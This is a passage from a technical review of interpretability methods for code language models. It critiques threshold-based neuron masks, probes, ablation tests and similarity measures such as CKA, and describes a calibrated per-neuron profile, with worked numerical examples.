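With an absolute threshold of 0.5, each unit is active on 1.2 per cent of prompts without the concept and 2.4 per cent of prompts with it. A consistency filter of 80 per cent removes every unit, so the method finds nothing.

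But the concept is easy to detect from the raw activations. The best linear classifier adds up all 100. The concept raises the sum by 10, while the standard deviation of the sum is only $\sqrt{100}\times 0.2=2$, so the two kinds of prompt are

$$\frac{100\times 0.1}{\sqrt{100}\times 0.2}=5$$

standard deviations apart. A cutoff halfway between them is 2.5 standard deviations from each average, which makes the classifier right about 99.4 per cent of the time.

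The table compares several ways of classifying a single prompt when half the prompts contain the concept.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sum of raw activations | 99.4% |
| Number of units above 0.05 | 98% |
| Number of units with absolute activation above 0.5 | 67% |
| Units that pass the 80 per cent filter | 50% (chance) |

Reducing each unit to two states loses little information here if the threshold is well placed. A cutoff of 0.05 is halfway between a unit's average activations with and without the concept, and about 60 per cent of units exceed it with the concept and 40 per cent without. A cutoff of 0.5 captures only rare extremes, with an average of 2.4 active units with the concept and 1.2 without. At that cutoff, each unit's state carries about 0.0014 bits of information about the concept, compared with 0.044 bits for its exact activation. In a real network, though, the best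 cutoff would differ from unit to unit, and finding it requires examples with and without the concept.

The consistency filter discards information that the masks still contain. Across 50 prompts, the 100 units produce 5,000 active-or-inactive readings. On average, about 120 of these are active with the concept and 62 without it, a difference far larger than chance would produce. Comparing activity rates would therefore reveal the concept even at a threshold of 0.5.

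The example assumes that the units vary independently, which makes summing them unusually effective. If the noise in every pair of units had a correlation of 0.1, the separation would fall from 5 to 1.5 standard deviations and the accuracy to 78 per cent. So the advantage over masks depends on how much noise the units share. Still, weak activity like this probably exists in Qwen, since Wilam found that linear probes recognised even concepts with very few concept-only units.

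### Density and chance overlap

The density of a mask, meaning the share of units it contains, also affects comparisons between concepts. If two random masks of density $p$ come from a layer of $N$ units, they share about $p^2N$ units, and their union contains about $(2p-p^2)N$. Their expected Jaccard similarity is therefore close to

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}.$$

This gives a chance score of about 0.03 at a density of 5 per cent, as mentioned earlier, but 0.82 at 90 per cent. Two unrelated concepts can therefore look nearly identical in a layer where most units are active.

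Subtracting the chance score $J_0$ and dividing by $1-J_0$ corrects for density, the same kind of rescaling that Gröger and colleagues use. A raw score of 0.20 at a density of 5 per cent and one of 0.85 at 90 per cent both become about 0.18. The formula for $J_0$ assumes every unit is equally likely to be active, but in real networks some units are active on most inputs, so unrelated concepts share more units than the formula predicts. Scores for mismatched or randomly chosen concepts are a better baseline.

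When two masks differ in size, their Jaccard similarity cannot exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. In layer 20 of Qwen, Wilam's concept-only sets contain 86 units for function definitions and 473 for `try`. Even if all 86 were among the 473, the similarity would be only 0.18. A low score for this pair is therefore weak evidence that the model processes the two constructs differently.

Density affects the concept fraction in the opposite direction. If the concept mask were unrelated to a checker mask of density $q$, the expected concept fraction would be $1-q$, which is 0.95 at a density of 5 per cent and 0.10 at 90 per cent. The largest possible concept fraction is $(1-q)/p$ whenever this is below 1, where $p$ is the density of the concept mask, because the concept-only units must lie outside the checker mask. If both masks contain 90 per cent of the units, the concept fraction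 cannot exceed 0.11. This limit applies to the nearly full masks in Qwen's late layers.

The density of a mask that covers a whole text can depend on the text's length. Under Carlson's rule, a feature counts as present if it is active on any token. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a thousand, independently of the topic. It will be present in about 10 per cent of texts with 100 tokens and 63 per cent of texts with 1,000. If an experiment's treatment leads people to write longer answers, many features could become more common without any change in what people discuss.

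### The threshold sweep in the dense models

In the sparse model of CSP-Atlas, grammatical constructs scored higher than builtins at all nine combinations of threshold and filter. The dense models gave much less support for any particular threshold. In July 2026, Wilam reported results for three:

| Threshold | Result in the dense models |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Masks contain every unit |
| 0.1 | Concept-only fractions are close to zero |
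| 0.5 | Differences between concepts appear |

The result at 0.1 is what we would expect if the masks were still nearly full. For instance, if the concept mask and the checker mask each contained 97 per cent of the units, the concept fraction could be at most 0.03.

Wilam used a threshold of 0.5 for the rest of the study because structure appeared at that value. This is a reasonable way to find a working setting, but the main results depend on a single threshold. He tested no thresholds above 0.5 or between 0.1 and 0.5, so the sweep does not show whether the ranking of concepts, or the gap between the layers where the two models peak, would be similar at 0.4 or 0.7.

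Every unit that passed the threshold was active in all variations of a prompt, so the consistency filter had no effect. This fits Wilam's reading of the units as stable concept detectors, but it would also happen if they had constant offsets. For instance, a unit whose activation stays between 2.8 and 3.2 on all code would pass the filter even though its activation carries no information about the concept.

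The checker prompts, which use the keyword outside its usual role, give some evidence on which reading is right. The average concept fraction for Python in Qwen was 0.074, so on average about 93 per cent of a concept's mask was also active on these prompts. The units active in both cases do not detect the construct itself. They could respond to the keyword, to Python code in general, or to nothing in particular.

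Subtracting the checker mask removes units that are always active, so constant offsets cannot explain the concept-only units. The 473 concept-only units for `try` in layer 20 could still respond to something other than the construct, such as the type of token at the end of the prompt. Using prompts that end on the same token in both groups would help test this.

The filter removed no units at all, which is surprising under either reading. Activations vary continuously, so some units should have averages close to 0.5 and pass the threshold on only some prompts. If a unit's activation is normally distributed across prompts, its average must be about 2.2 standard deviations above the threshold for it to have an even chance of being active on all 50. Perhaps activations vary so little within a group that very few units pass on only some prompts. Or some step may average the activations over prompts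 before applying the threshold, in which case the filter could never remove anything. Wilam's released code should make this easy to check.

### Measurements of the cost

The available measurements of what thresholding discards come from SAE features and similar learned concepts rather than neurons, so they are only a rough guide for neuron masks.

Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Does AI See like Art Historians?*. They cut paintings into patches, asked the vision-language model Qwen3 to assign each patch to one of five styles, and recorded its residual stream as it began to answer. They then used matrix factorisation to express these activations as sparse, non-negative combinations of learned concepts. A linear probe on the concept activations predicted the model's answer with up to 95 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was 85 per cent when the probe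 received only a binary record of which concepts were active.

By these figures, binarising tripled the error rate from 5 to 15 per cent. The threshold was strict, keeping only the top tenth of non-zero activations, or two to three concepts per patch. That is enough in principle to distinguish five styles, and the probe's accuracy stayed well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing evenly. But the comparison does not show whether losing the weaker concepts or losing the magnitudes of the stronger ones mattered more, since binarising removed both. Setting the weaker activations to zero while keeping the other magnitudes would separate the two effects. The concepts also have no negative activations, so binarising them cannot lose a sign. Neuron masks could lose signs as well, and so discard more.

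In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) set less active features to zero and left the others' magnitudes intact. They studied how image classifiers forget an earlier task when learning a new one, using an SAE trained on the network's activations after the first task. A feature counted as active for the task if it exceeded its own average on at least 5 per cent of the training images. To test this rule, they removed the contribution of all other features from the network's activations. Probes that identify an image's class kept most of their accuracy on both datasets and with all four training methods.

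This suggests that removing rare and weak features can have little effect on accuracy, but it does not support a filter as strict as 80 per cent. One of the tasks had five equally common classes, so a feature could pass the 5 per cent rule by exceeding its average on only a quarter of the images in a single class. An 80 per cent filter within that class would remove such a feature. Accuracy also changed little in a further test with cutoffs from 0.6 to 20 per cent. It fell slightly more at cutoffs below 5 per cent, even though these keep more features, so small differences between cutoffs may not mean much.

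The main experiment by Filus and colleagues shows more clearly that inactive features are not necessarily absent. After the network learned the second task, many features for the first no longer counted as active. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones restored many of these features. The researchers also used a separate classifier to predict, from the network's raw activations, whether each feature that had become inactive had originally been active on an image. It had some success with every feature they examined. For one feature that the linear map did not restore, the classifier's average accuracy on images with and without the feature was 88 per cent. The binary rule alone would have suggested that the network had lost this information. Two code models could likewise appear to differ on a concept that is readable in both but above the threshold in only one.

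The choice of unit, like thresholding, affects how much information is lost. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the SAE features of Gemma 2 2B into 270 sets with similar responses across tasks. A language model wrote a description of each set, and the researchers tested how well the descriptions predicted which sets would respond most strongly to new examples. Across 40 held-out datasets, the predictions were more accurate than those from a baseline that used neurons.

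Sun and colleagues kept the SAE activations as continuous values, so their result does not measure what thresholding discards. By the data-processing inequality, SAE features cannot contain more information than the residual stream from which the SAE computes them. Their advantage is that they are easier to describe, probably because many neurons are polysemantic.

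## Checking thresholded measures against linear probes and ablation

In Qwen, linear probes recognise even those Python constructs for which Wilam's masks contain very few concept-only units. The two results are compatible because the methods answer different questions. A probe tests whether a linear classifier can read a property from the activations. A mask lists the units that respond strongly. An ablation tests whether the model's predictions depend on chosen units. Three invented units show how the answers can differ at a threshold of 0.5:

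| Unit | `for` loop | "for" in a comment | Do later layers use it? | Probe separates the prompts? | In the concept-only set? | Does ablation change predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 3.0 | 3.0 | Yes | No | No | Yes, for both kinds of prompt |

### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may reach high accuracy by memorising them instead of reading a property that the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to assign one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can do well on this task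 only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the large nonlinear one is nearly as accurate on random tags, which it has to memorise. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer had an accuracy of 97.2 per cent and a selectivity of 26.0, compared with 96.6 per cent and 31.4 on the second. The first layer's accuracy may be higher only because it makes words easier to identify. A small difference in probe accuracy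 is therefore weak evidence that one layer represents a concept better than another.

Control tasks have weaknesses too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The paper concludes that the best model for the control task is one that only memorises, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5 per cent on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests in the same study suggested that it was selective. The random tags depend on which word is present, and a language model's activations are likely to encode that word, so the control task's assumption that the activations contain no information about the tags is doubtful.

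An alternative is to score probes by description length instead of accuracy. Description length is roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so labels that need a complicated probe or many examples take more bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this approach doesn't require tuning the probe for selectivity.

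High selectivity doesn't show which property the probe uses, either. If all `for` loops come from long prompts and all comments from short ones, a probe that uses only prompt length will have high accuracy and high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, which is too strong when another property varies with the target.

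A control can target such a property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning would succeed when patched into the model. Success depended on a state's position in the chain, so one control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main comparison scored higher than this control. For code, one could shuffle the "concept" and "checker" labels among prompts of the same length that end on the same token.

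In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam compares his checker prompts to a control task because they remove what the keyword alone explains. The comparison is only partly right, since checker prompts stop a probe from relying on the keyword but do not measure how much the probe can memorise.

### Decodable but unused

Even a selective probe does not show that the network uses what the probe reads. Information may remain in the residual stream after the network has finished with it, or enter the stream as a by-product of another computation. Elazar and co-authors tested for use by removing the direction that a probe had found and measuring how much the model's performance fell. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and probe weights $\mathbf{w}$, the simplest way to remove the direction is

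$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}-\frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}.$$

With $\mathbf{w}=(0.6, 0.8)$ and $\mathbf{x}=(2, 1)$, removing the component of $\mathbf{x}$ along $\mathbf{w}$ gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the probe's weighted sum falls from 2 to 0. The component perpendicular to $\mathbf{w}$ stays the same. A new probe may still detect the concept along another direction, and then one has to repeat the removal.

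In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) compared decodability with a measure of how sensitive the model's loss is to a concept's directions. They followed 12 linguistic concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. For each concept, they calculated what share of the squared loss gradient lay along the probe's directions and compared it with the share for random directions. The score is the number of times the random share must double to equal the concept's share. In a stream of 2,048 dimensions, ten random directions have an expected share of 0.49 per cent, so a concept with ten directions and a share of 1.95 per cent would score 2. They then subtracted the score for a control task.

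Probe scores usually rose during training and then levelled off. The loss-based score often peaked early and then fell, for example for parts of speech, while for other concepts it had several peaks. So a concept can remain easy to decode even when the loss has become less sensitive to small changes along its directions. The loss-based score measures sensitivity to these small changes rather than the effect of removing the information, so a low score does not prove that the model has stopped using the concept.

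*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues split a layer's activations into components and learned a weight between 0 and 1 for each. They then rebuilt the activations from the weighted components and put them back into the model. They chose the weights for one of four goals, with the same penalty on the total weight. One goal was to reconstruct the final checkpoint's activations from those of an earlier checkpoint. The other three concern a single checkpoint and are more relevant here:

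| Goal | Total weight kept | Loss of accuracy in the model | Activation variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activations | 73.0% | 0.37 points | 21.5% |
| Preserve what a trained linear map can decode | 83.4% | 0.47 points | 27.0% |
| Preserve the model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.80 points | 95.9% |

The figures are medians across seven language models. A reconstruction that missed nearly all the variation in a layer reduced the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point, while preserving decodable information took more than twelve times as much weight. The contrast may be overstated because Bernas and colleagues tested only one penalty, and a penalty of the same size can be stronger relative to one goal than to the other. They also seem to have replaced the activations at only one position in each text, so later attention layers could recover information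 from other tokens. Still, the results make it unlikely that everything a probe can decode matters equally to the prediction.

### The ablation test in Qwen

Wilam tested whether Qwen uses the units in its Python masks by setting a construct's concept-only units to zero in one layer. He measured the change in the log-probability of a target token on concept prompts and on matched checker prompts:

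$$\Delta=\left(\log P_{\text{ablated}}-\log P\right)_{\text{concept}}-\left(\log P_{\text{ablated}}-\log P\right)_{\text{checker}}.$$

A negative $\Delta$ means ablation worsens predictions more on concept prompts than on checker prompts. Wilam compared $\Delta$ with its value for random sets of the same size, at the layer where the effect peaked.

| Construct | Units | Layer | $\Delta$, concept-only units | $\Delta$, random units | Result |
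|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 72 | 21 | −0.054 | −0.007 | Pass |
| Try | 473 | 20 | −0.053 | +0.066 | Pass |
| While | 299 | 19 | −0.051 | +0.042 | Pass |
| Assert | 176 | 18 | −0.032 | +0.004 | Pass |
| Function definition | 86 | 20 | −0.018 | −0.009 | Marginal |
| For | 44 | 21 | −0.015 | −0.001 | Marginal |
| Break | 362 | 19 | −0.032 | −0.066 | Fail |

The effects are small. With natural logarithms, a $\Delta$ of −0.054 could mean that a token's probability falls from 50 to 47.4 per cent on concept prompts and stays the same on checker prompts. The small size is not surprising, because the ablation removes only what one layer adds to a few coordinates of the residual stream and leaves the other 27 layers' contributions in place.

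The random comparisons vary more than the effects. Random units gave +0.066 for Try and −0.066 for Break, a difference more than twice the largest effect of any concept-only set. More than half of Try's margin of 0.119 comes from its random value. Import is more convincing than Try because its random value is close to zero and its set contains only 72 units. But the preprint gives one value for each random comparison without its spread, so even for Import it is unclear how often a random set would do as much damage. In Wilam's later ablations of other neuron sets, a few random sets did unusually large damage.

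Six of the seven constructs had a more negative $\Delta$ than their random units. If each construct had an even chance of this, it would happen for six or more of them about 6 per cent of the time. The choice of layer also favours the concept-only units, because Wilam picked the layer where the effect was greatest. The comparison would be fairer if each random set were also measured at the layer where its own effect was greatest.

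Zeroing a unit can also do damage even when the unit carries no information. If its activation is always close to 3, for example, later layers may rely on that constant. Random sets control for this only if their activations are as large as those of the concept-only units, which all exceed the threshold of 0.5 on concept prompts. Replacing each activation with its average over ordinary code, instead of with zero, would reduce the problem.

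Wilam calls the result a double dissociation. The term usually also requires the reverse ablation, in which removing the token-only units hurts predictions more on checker prompts, but his criterion doesn't include this test.

The effects peaked at layers 18 to 21, close to the layers where Qwen's concept fraction is highest. Wilam takes this as causal support for the location he found with masks. But concept-only sets with fewer than about 20 units had no measurable effect, so effects could appear only in layers with large enough sets. Ablating the same number of units in every layer would separate the importance of a layer from the size of its mask.

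The test covers one of the study's four combinations of model and language. Wilam explains that DeepSeek's masks have no clear peak layer, so testing them would require ablating several layers together. The test gives modest evidence that some of Qwen's masks matter to its predictions, but no causal evidence that Qwen and DeepSeek process constructs at different depths.

### Agreement between probes and masks

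Wilam also trained a probe in each of Qwen's 28 layers for each of 24 Python constructs that have a keyword. The probes separated concept prompts from checker prompts with 97.6 to 99.7 per cent accuracy at every layer. He then tested whether constructs with similar probe directions also have similar concept-only sets. For each of the 276 pairs of constructs, he calculated the cosine similarity of their probe directions and the Jaccard similarity of their concept-only sets. The Pearson correlation between the two similarities was highest in layer 20, at $r=0.645$.

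With this correlation, a linear fit on one measure accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in the other. Constructs whose sets overlap more tend to have more similar probe directions, which supports the coarse structure of the masks.

The 276 pairs provide weaker evidence than 276 independent observations would, because each construct appears in 23 of them. If the mask for `break` is unreliable, all 23 of its pairs are affected. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.645 would be 0.57 to 0.71 with 276 independent observations, but 0.33 to 0.83 with 24. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the wider interval shows how uncertain the correlation could be with only 24 constructs. Layer 20 is also the best of 28 layers, so its correlation is likely to be somewhat inflated.

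A permutation test can account for both problems. It shuffles whole constructs instead of individual pairs:

1. For every layer, make a 24-by-24 table of probe cosines and another of Jaccard similarities.
2. Put the construct names of the Jaccard tables in a random order, moving rows and columns together and using the same order in every layer.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two tables in each layer and keep the highest of the 28.
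4. Repeat this 9,999 times.
5. Add 1 to the number of shuffled results that reach at least 0.645 and divide by 10,000. This is the p-value.

Because rows and columns move together, all 23 values for `break` stay together and receive another construct's name. The shuffled tables therefore keep the same kind of dependence as the real ones. Taking the highest value in each round accounts for the choice of layer. Wilam used permutations to test his Rust clusters but reports no such test for this correlation.

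A correlation of 0.645 would probably pass the test, but that would only rule out a chance match between the tables. The six constructs with no nested body could produce much of the correlation if they resemble one another by both measures. Shuffling names only within that group and within the remaining 18 constructs would test for agreement beyond this split. Mask size could also contribute, since it limits how high a Jaccard score can be. Both methods use the same kinds of prompts, so both may score two constructs as similar if their prompts share wording.

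#### Reasons for disagreement

Wilam attributes the remaining disagreement to weak activity spread over many units, which a probe can use and a threshold of 0.5 removes. This is plausible, but noise could have the same effect. If repeated measurements of the Jaccard scores correlated at 0.8 and those of the probe cosines at 0.6, the highest correlation one could expect between the two would be

$$\sqrt{0.8\times 0.6}=0.69 .$$

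The observed 0.645 would then be close to complete agreement. Retraining the probes on resampled prompts, as Reblitz-Richardson did in his study of moral knowledge, would show how stable the probes' directions are. One could also recompute the masks from the same samples.

The methods can also disagree when neither gives noisy results, because a probe's weights do not measure how strongly units respond. Suppose unit 1 contains a signal plus noise and unit 2 contains only the same noise. The best probe subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the noise, so unit 2 gets a large weight although it does not respond to the concept. A mask should leave unit 2 out of the concept-only set.

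For constructs with few concept-only units, ablation had no measurable effect, but probes still exceeded 97 per cent. Wilam concludes that the representation exists below the threshold. The probes support this but do not show whether Qwen uses the representation. Removing the probe's direction from the activations on these prompts would be a good next test.

### Why probes are no gold standard

The July probes were almost perfect from the first layer onwards, so they cannot show where Qwen represents a construct best. A probe might separate the prompts by using a quotation mark or a `#` to identify strings and comments, without detecting a `for` loop. An early layer could easily pass on this information.

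Wilam examined this ceiling more closely in OpenCoder-1.5B. He trained probes on the residual stream for 164 constructs and tested them on held-out structural variants of each construct. The median accuracy was 0.653 in an untrained model and at least 0.998 at each of the three trained checkpoints, where 145 to 148 constructs reached 0.99 or more.

The untrained result of 0.653 is above chance because random weights still carry information from the prompt into the activations. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, the accuracy expected with no usable information. The untrained result is a fairer baseline for measuring what training added.

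Probe accuracies near 1 differ too little to rank constructs or layers. On 1,440 test prompts, accuracies of 0.998 and 0.999 correspond to about three errors and about one. A harder task avoided this problem only in the untrained model. When Wilam trained probes to distinguish two roles of the same token, such as `for` in a loop and `for` in a comprehension, accuracy was 0.68 to 0.75 in the untrained model, but the median was 0.999 from the first trained checkpoint onwards.

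One can also measure the margin, which is how far the held-out prompts lie from the probe's boundary. The median margin was 3.2 in the untrained model, rose to 13.8 after 4.19 billion tokens and 16.5 after 84 billion, then fell to 14.8 at the end of pretraining. The margin therefore captures changes that accuracy misses, but it gives only one number per construct and does not identify the neurons involved.

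If linear probes reach near-perfect accuracy in both models, a linear classifier can recover the distinction from either one. This result gives no reason to prefer one model's mask over the other's, and it neither confirms nor refutes a gap in depth.

### What CKA has in common with probes

Geometric similarity scores are closely related to probes. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that linear CKA measures the average similarity between the outputs of two networks' linear decoders over many possible tasks.

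A task is a list $\mathbf{z}$ of target numbers, one per prompt. In the earlier example with a `for` loop, a `while` loop and an import statement, a decoder for the task (1, 1, −2) has to separate the loops from the import. With the penalty on decoder weights that corresponds to CKA, the best decoders for networks A and B give outputs proportional to $K\mathbf{z}$ and $L\mathbf{z}$, where $K$ and $L$ are the tables of centred dot products from that example.

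| Task | Targets | Output from A | Output from B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops or import | (1, 1, −2) | (12, 3, −15) | (6, 3, −9) | 0.99 |
| `for` or `while` | (1, −1, 0) | (4, −1, −3) | (2, −1, −1) | 0.96 |

If the targets for different prompts are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the average dot product of the two outputs is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(K\mathbf{z})\cdot(L\mathbf{z})\right]=\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}.$$

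This is the numerator of CKA. Dividing by the corresponding values for each network with itself gives the score of 0.98 found earlier. CCA has the same interpretation, except that the penalty is on the size of the decoder's outputs instead of its weights. A decoder can then use large weights to read low-variance directions, so these directions count as much as the others.

The average covers every possible assignment of targets to prompts, and hardly any of these tasks corresponds to a real concept. Harvey and colleagues suggest that one can use a fixed task instead. For Wilam's inventory, the targets could be 1 for concept prompts and −1 for checker prompts, which would give a similarity score for each construct without matching any neurons. But if the decoders in both models were nearly perfect, their outputs would be nearly identical, and this score could reach a ceiling too.

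The theory also concerns decoders that predict numbers by linear regression, whereas Wilam's probes are logistic classifiers, and this difference can matter. *GULP* (2022) introduced a distance based on how differently two representations perform in regression with a penalty on large weights. In preliminary experiments, this distance failed to predict generalisation when the task changed from linear to logistic prediction.

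Harvey and colleagues prove that if the Procrustes distance between two networks is small, the average distance between their decoders' outputs must also be small. The reverse holds only when the activations vary mainly along a few directions.

### Similar decoding with different neurons

If CKA summarises what linear decoders can read, it may miss differences in how individual neurons respond. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues demonstrated this in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They added a term to the training loss that makes neurons with the same preferred digit respond more alike. The neurons then formed clusters specialised for particular digits, whereas neurons in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent.

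To compare the neurons, Bertram and colleagues treated each one as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs. They call the resulting cloud of points the encoding manifold. Their similarity score, based on Gromov–Wasserstein distance, compares the distances between points in two clouds and needs no matching of neurons in advance. The comparison with ordinary networks gave these averages over 20 seeds:

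| Score | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron responses | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the changes in the first three scores was statistically significant, which fits their invariance to rotation. The difference between the networks may still affect accuracy, which on strongly blurred digits was 31.8 per cent for the ordinary networks and 28.2 per cent for the clustered ones. However, the extra training term may have caused that drop in some other way. The networks are also far smaller than a code model.

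Bertram and colleagues also found that small groups of neurons can reproduce the scores of a whole population. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, all the decoding measures came close to their maximum with the most informative 5 per cent of neurons. RSA and CKA stayed high even for randomly chosen neurons. A classifier's success with only the units in a mask is therefore poor evidence that those units are the main neurons for a concept.

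Code models can have a high CKA score and still have different masks, because masks depend on the responses of individual units. But the results on digit networks don't show that masks are a valid measure, since a fixed threshold can produce different masks when only the activation scale differs.

### Agreement among neuron-ranking methods

There is no list of the correct neurons for a concept, so researchers sometimes check whether different methods select the same ones. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on BERT and two related models. For concepts such as parts of speech, it compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons each method selected from the 768 dimensions in a layer's output. These "neurons" are closer to output coordinates than to the hidden units of an MLP block.

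The Probeless method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations with and without the concept. The IoU method applies a threshold to each neuron's activations and computes the Jaccard similarity between the tokens above the threshold and the tokens that belong to the concept. The elastic-net method trains a linear probe with two penalties on its weights and ranks neurons by the size of those weights.

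Probeless shared up to 66 per cent of its top neurons in BERT with elastic net, which trains a classifier, but at most 30 per cent with IoU, which works directly from activations as Probeless does. The average overlap with all the other methods was 0.269 for Probeless, 0.156 for IoU and 0.021 for a random ranking. So the methods' selections overlap much more than chance would produce, but the choice of method still changes many of the selected neurons. Fan and colleagues suggest that IoU may select neurons that often exceed the threshold whether or not the concept is present, the same problem that always-active units cause in Wilam's masks.

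They also show why classifier accuracy is a poor test of these lists. A classifier for parts of speech reached 81 per cent accuracy with 30 random neurons and 92 per cent with 100. The best-scoring list of 100 neurons, which came from another classifier, reached 98 per cent, and the Probeless list reached 96 per cent. Accuracy therefore differs little between good lists and random ones, and the test may favour methods that themselves use classifiers.

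Fan and colleagues acknowledge limits to judging a method by its agreement with others: several similar methods can outvote a different one, and a method that finds a separate but equally valid set of neurons would score badly. For Wilam's constructs, one could rank Qwen's units by their difference in average activation between concept and checker prompts, then compare the top of that list with the concept-only set. If the overlap were as low as that between Probeless and IoU, the neurons identified for a construct would depend heavily on whether a threshold was used.

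## Replacing the fixed threshold with a calibrated reading

A threshold of 0.5 gives every unit the same cutoff, whatever its usual scale, and Wilam computed the masks for Qwen and DeepSeek without a repeat measurement. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, he replaces each neuron's on-or-off state with a number in units of that neuron's ordinary variation, and he measures each construct twice with different prompts. He has shown the method on only one model, OpenCoder-1.5B, so its use for comparing models is still a proposal.

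| | Masks in Qwen and DeepSeek | Calibrated profile in OpenCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Output coordinate | Hidden neuron |
| Position | Last token of the prompt | First token of the construct |
| Value | Active or inactive at 0.5 | Signed number in units of the neuron's own spread |
| Correction for the keyword | Subtract a set of units | Subtract an average activation |
| Prompts | One collection | Two separate draws |

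### From prompts to one number per neuron

Wilam measured how often different names, nesting levels and neighbouring constructs occur in about 253,000 public Python files. A generator then writes prompts that follow those rates, in three groups:

- Concept prompts contain the construct in its usual role.
- Checker prompts contain its token outside that role. For 18 constructs, this now includes another grammatical role, such as the `for` of a list comprehension.
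- Baseline prompts are ordinary code with no target construct.

Each construct gets 720 concept prompts and 720 checker prompts. Each group of 720 combines eight basic code structures with 90 variations of names and surroundings.

Wilam records hidden-neuron activations at the construct's first token, such as the `for` of a loop. This avoids a problem in the earlier method, where the keyword's distance from the last token could differ between concept and checker prompts. But OpenCoder cannot attend to later tokens, so the activation at `for` cannot depend on the rest of the loop. The profile therefore measures how the model separates a loop from a comment using only the text up to and including `for`.

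Let $x_{jp}$ be the activation of neuron $j$ on prompt $p$. Let $\mu_{jc}$ and $\sigma_{jc}$ be the neuron's mean and spread on the baseline prompts at positions of kind $c$. There are 20 kinds of position, from four classes of token (such as keyword or identifier) and five fifths of the prompt's length. With $A$ the concept prompts and $B$ the checker prompts, the neuron's entry in the profile is

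$$\pi_j=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p\in A}\frac{x_{jp}-\mu_{jc(p)}}{\sigma_{jc(p)}}-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}\frac{x_{jp}-\mu_{jc(p)}}{\sigma_{jc(p)}} .$$

Here is the calculation for an invented neuron with two prompts in each group:

| Prompt | Position of "for" | Activation | Ordinary mean and spread | Standardised activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Second fifth | 1.4 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Loop | Fourth fifth | 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 2.0 |
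| Comment | Second fifth | 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.5 |
| String | Fourth fifth | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.5 |

The average is 2.5 for the loops and 0.5 for the checker prompts, so the entry is 2.0. This means the neuron's response to the loop is two of its ordinary spreads higher than its response to the word alone. Multiplying all its activations by ten would also multiply its ordinary mean and spread by ten, so the entry would stay at 2.0. A neuron whose activation is always near 3 gets an entry near zero. A neuron with an activation of 0.3 in loops and 0.1 in comments gets an entry of 4 if its ordinary spread is 0.05, although a threshold of 0.5 would miss it.

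Wilam calls the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest entries the construct's carriers, which in OpenCoder means 7,373 of 147,456 hidden neurons. This is still a cutoff, but it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations. Every construct has the same number of carriers, so this number can't be used to tell whether one construct involves more neurons than another.

The two draws of prompts use the same eight code structures with different names and surroundings. If the cosine between the two resulting profiles is $\cos$, the noise unit is

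$$d=\sqrt{2(1-\cos)},$$

which is the distance between the profiles after scaling both to length 1. The median cosine in OpenCoder is 0.986, which gives $d=0.167$. Two profiles with a cosine of 0.90 are 0.447 apart, or 2.7 noise units. The noise unit covers only surface details, because both draws share their code structures. Wilam resamples the eight structures to estimate how much the choice of structure matters.

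### What the checks found

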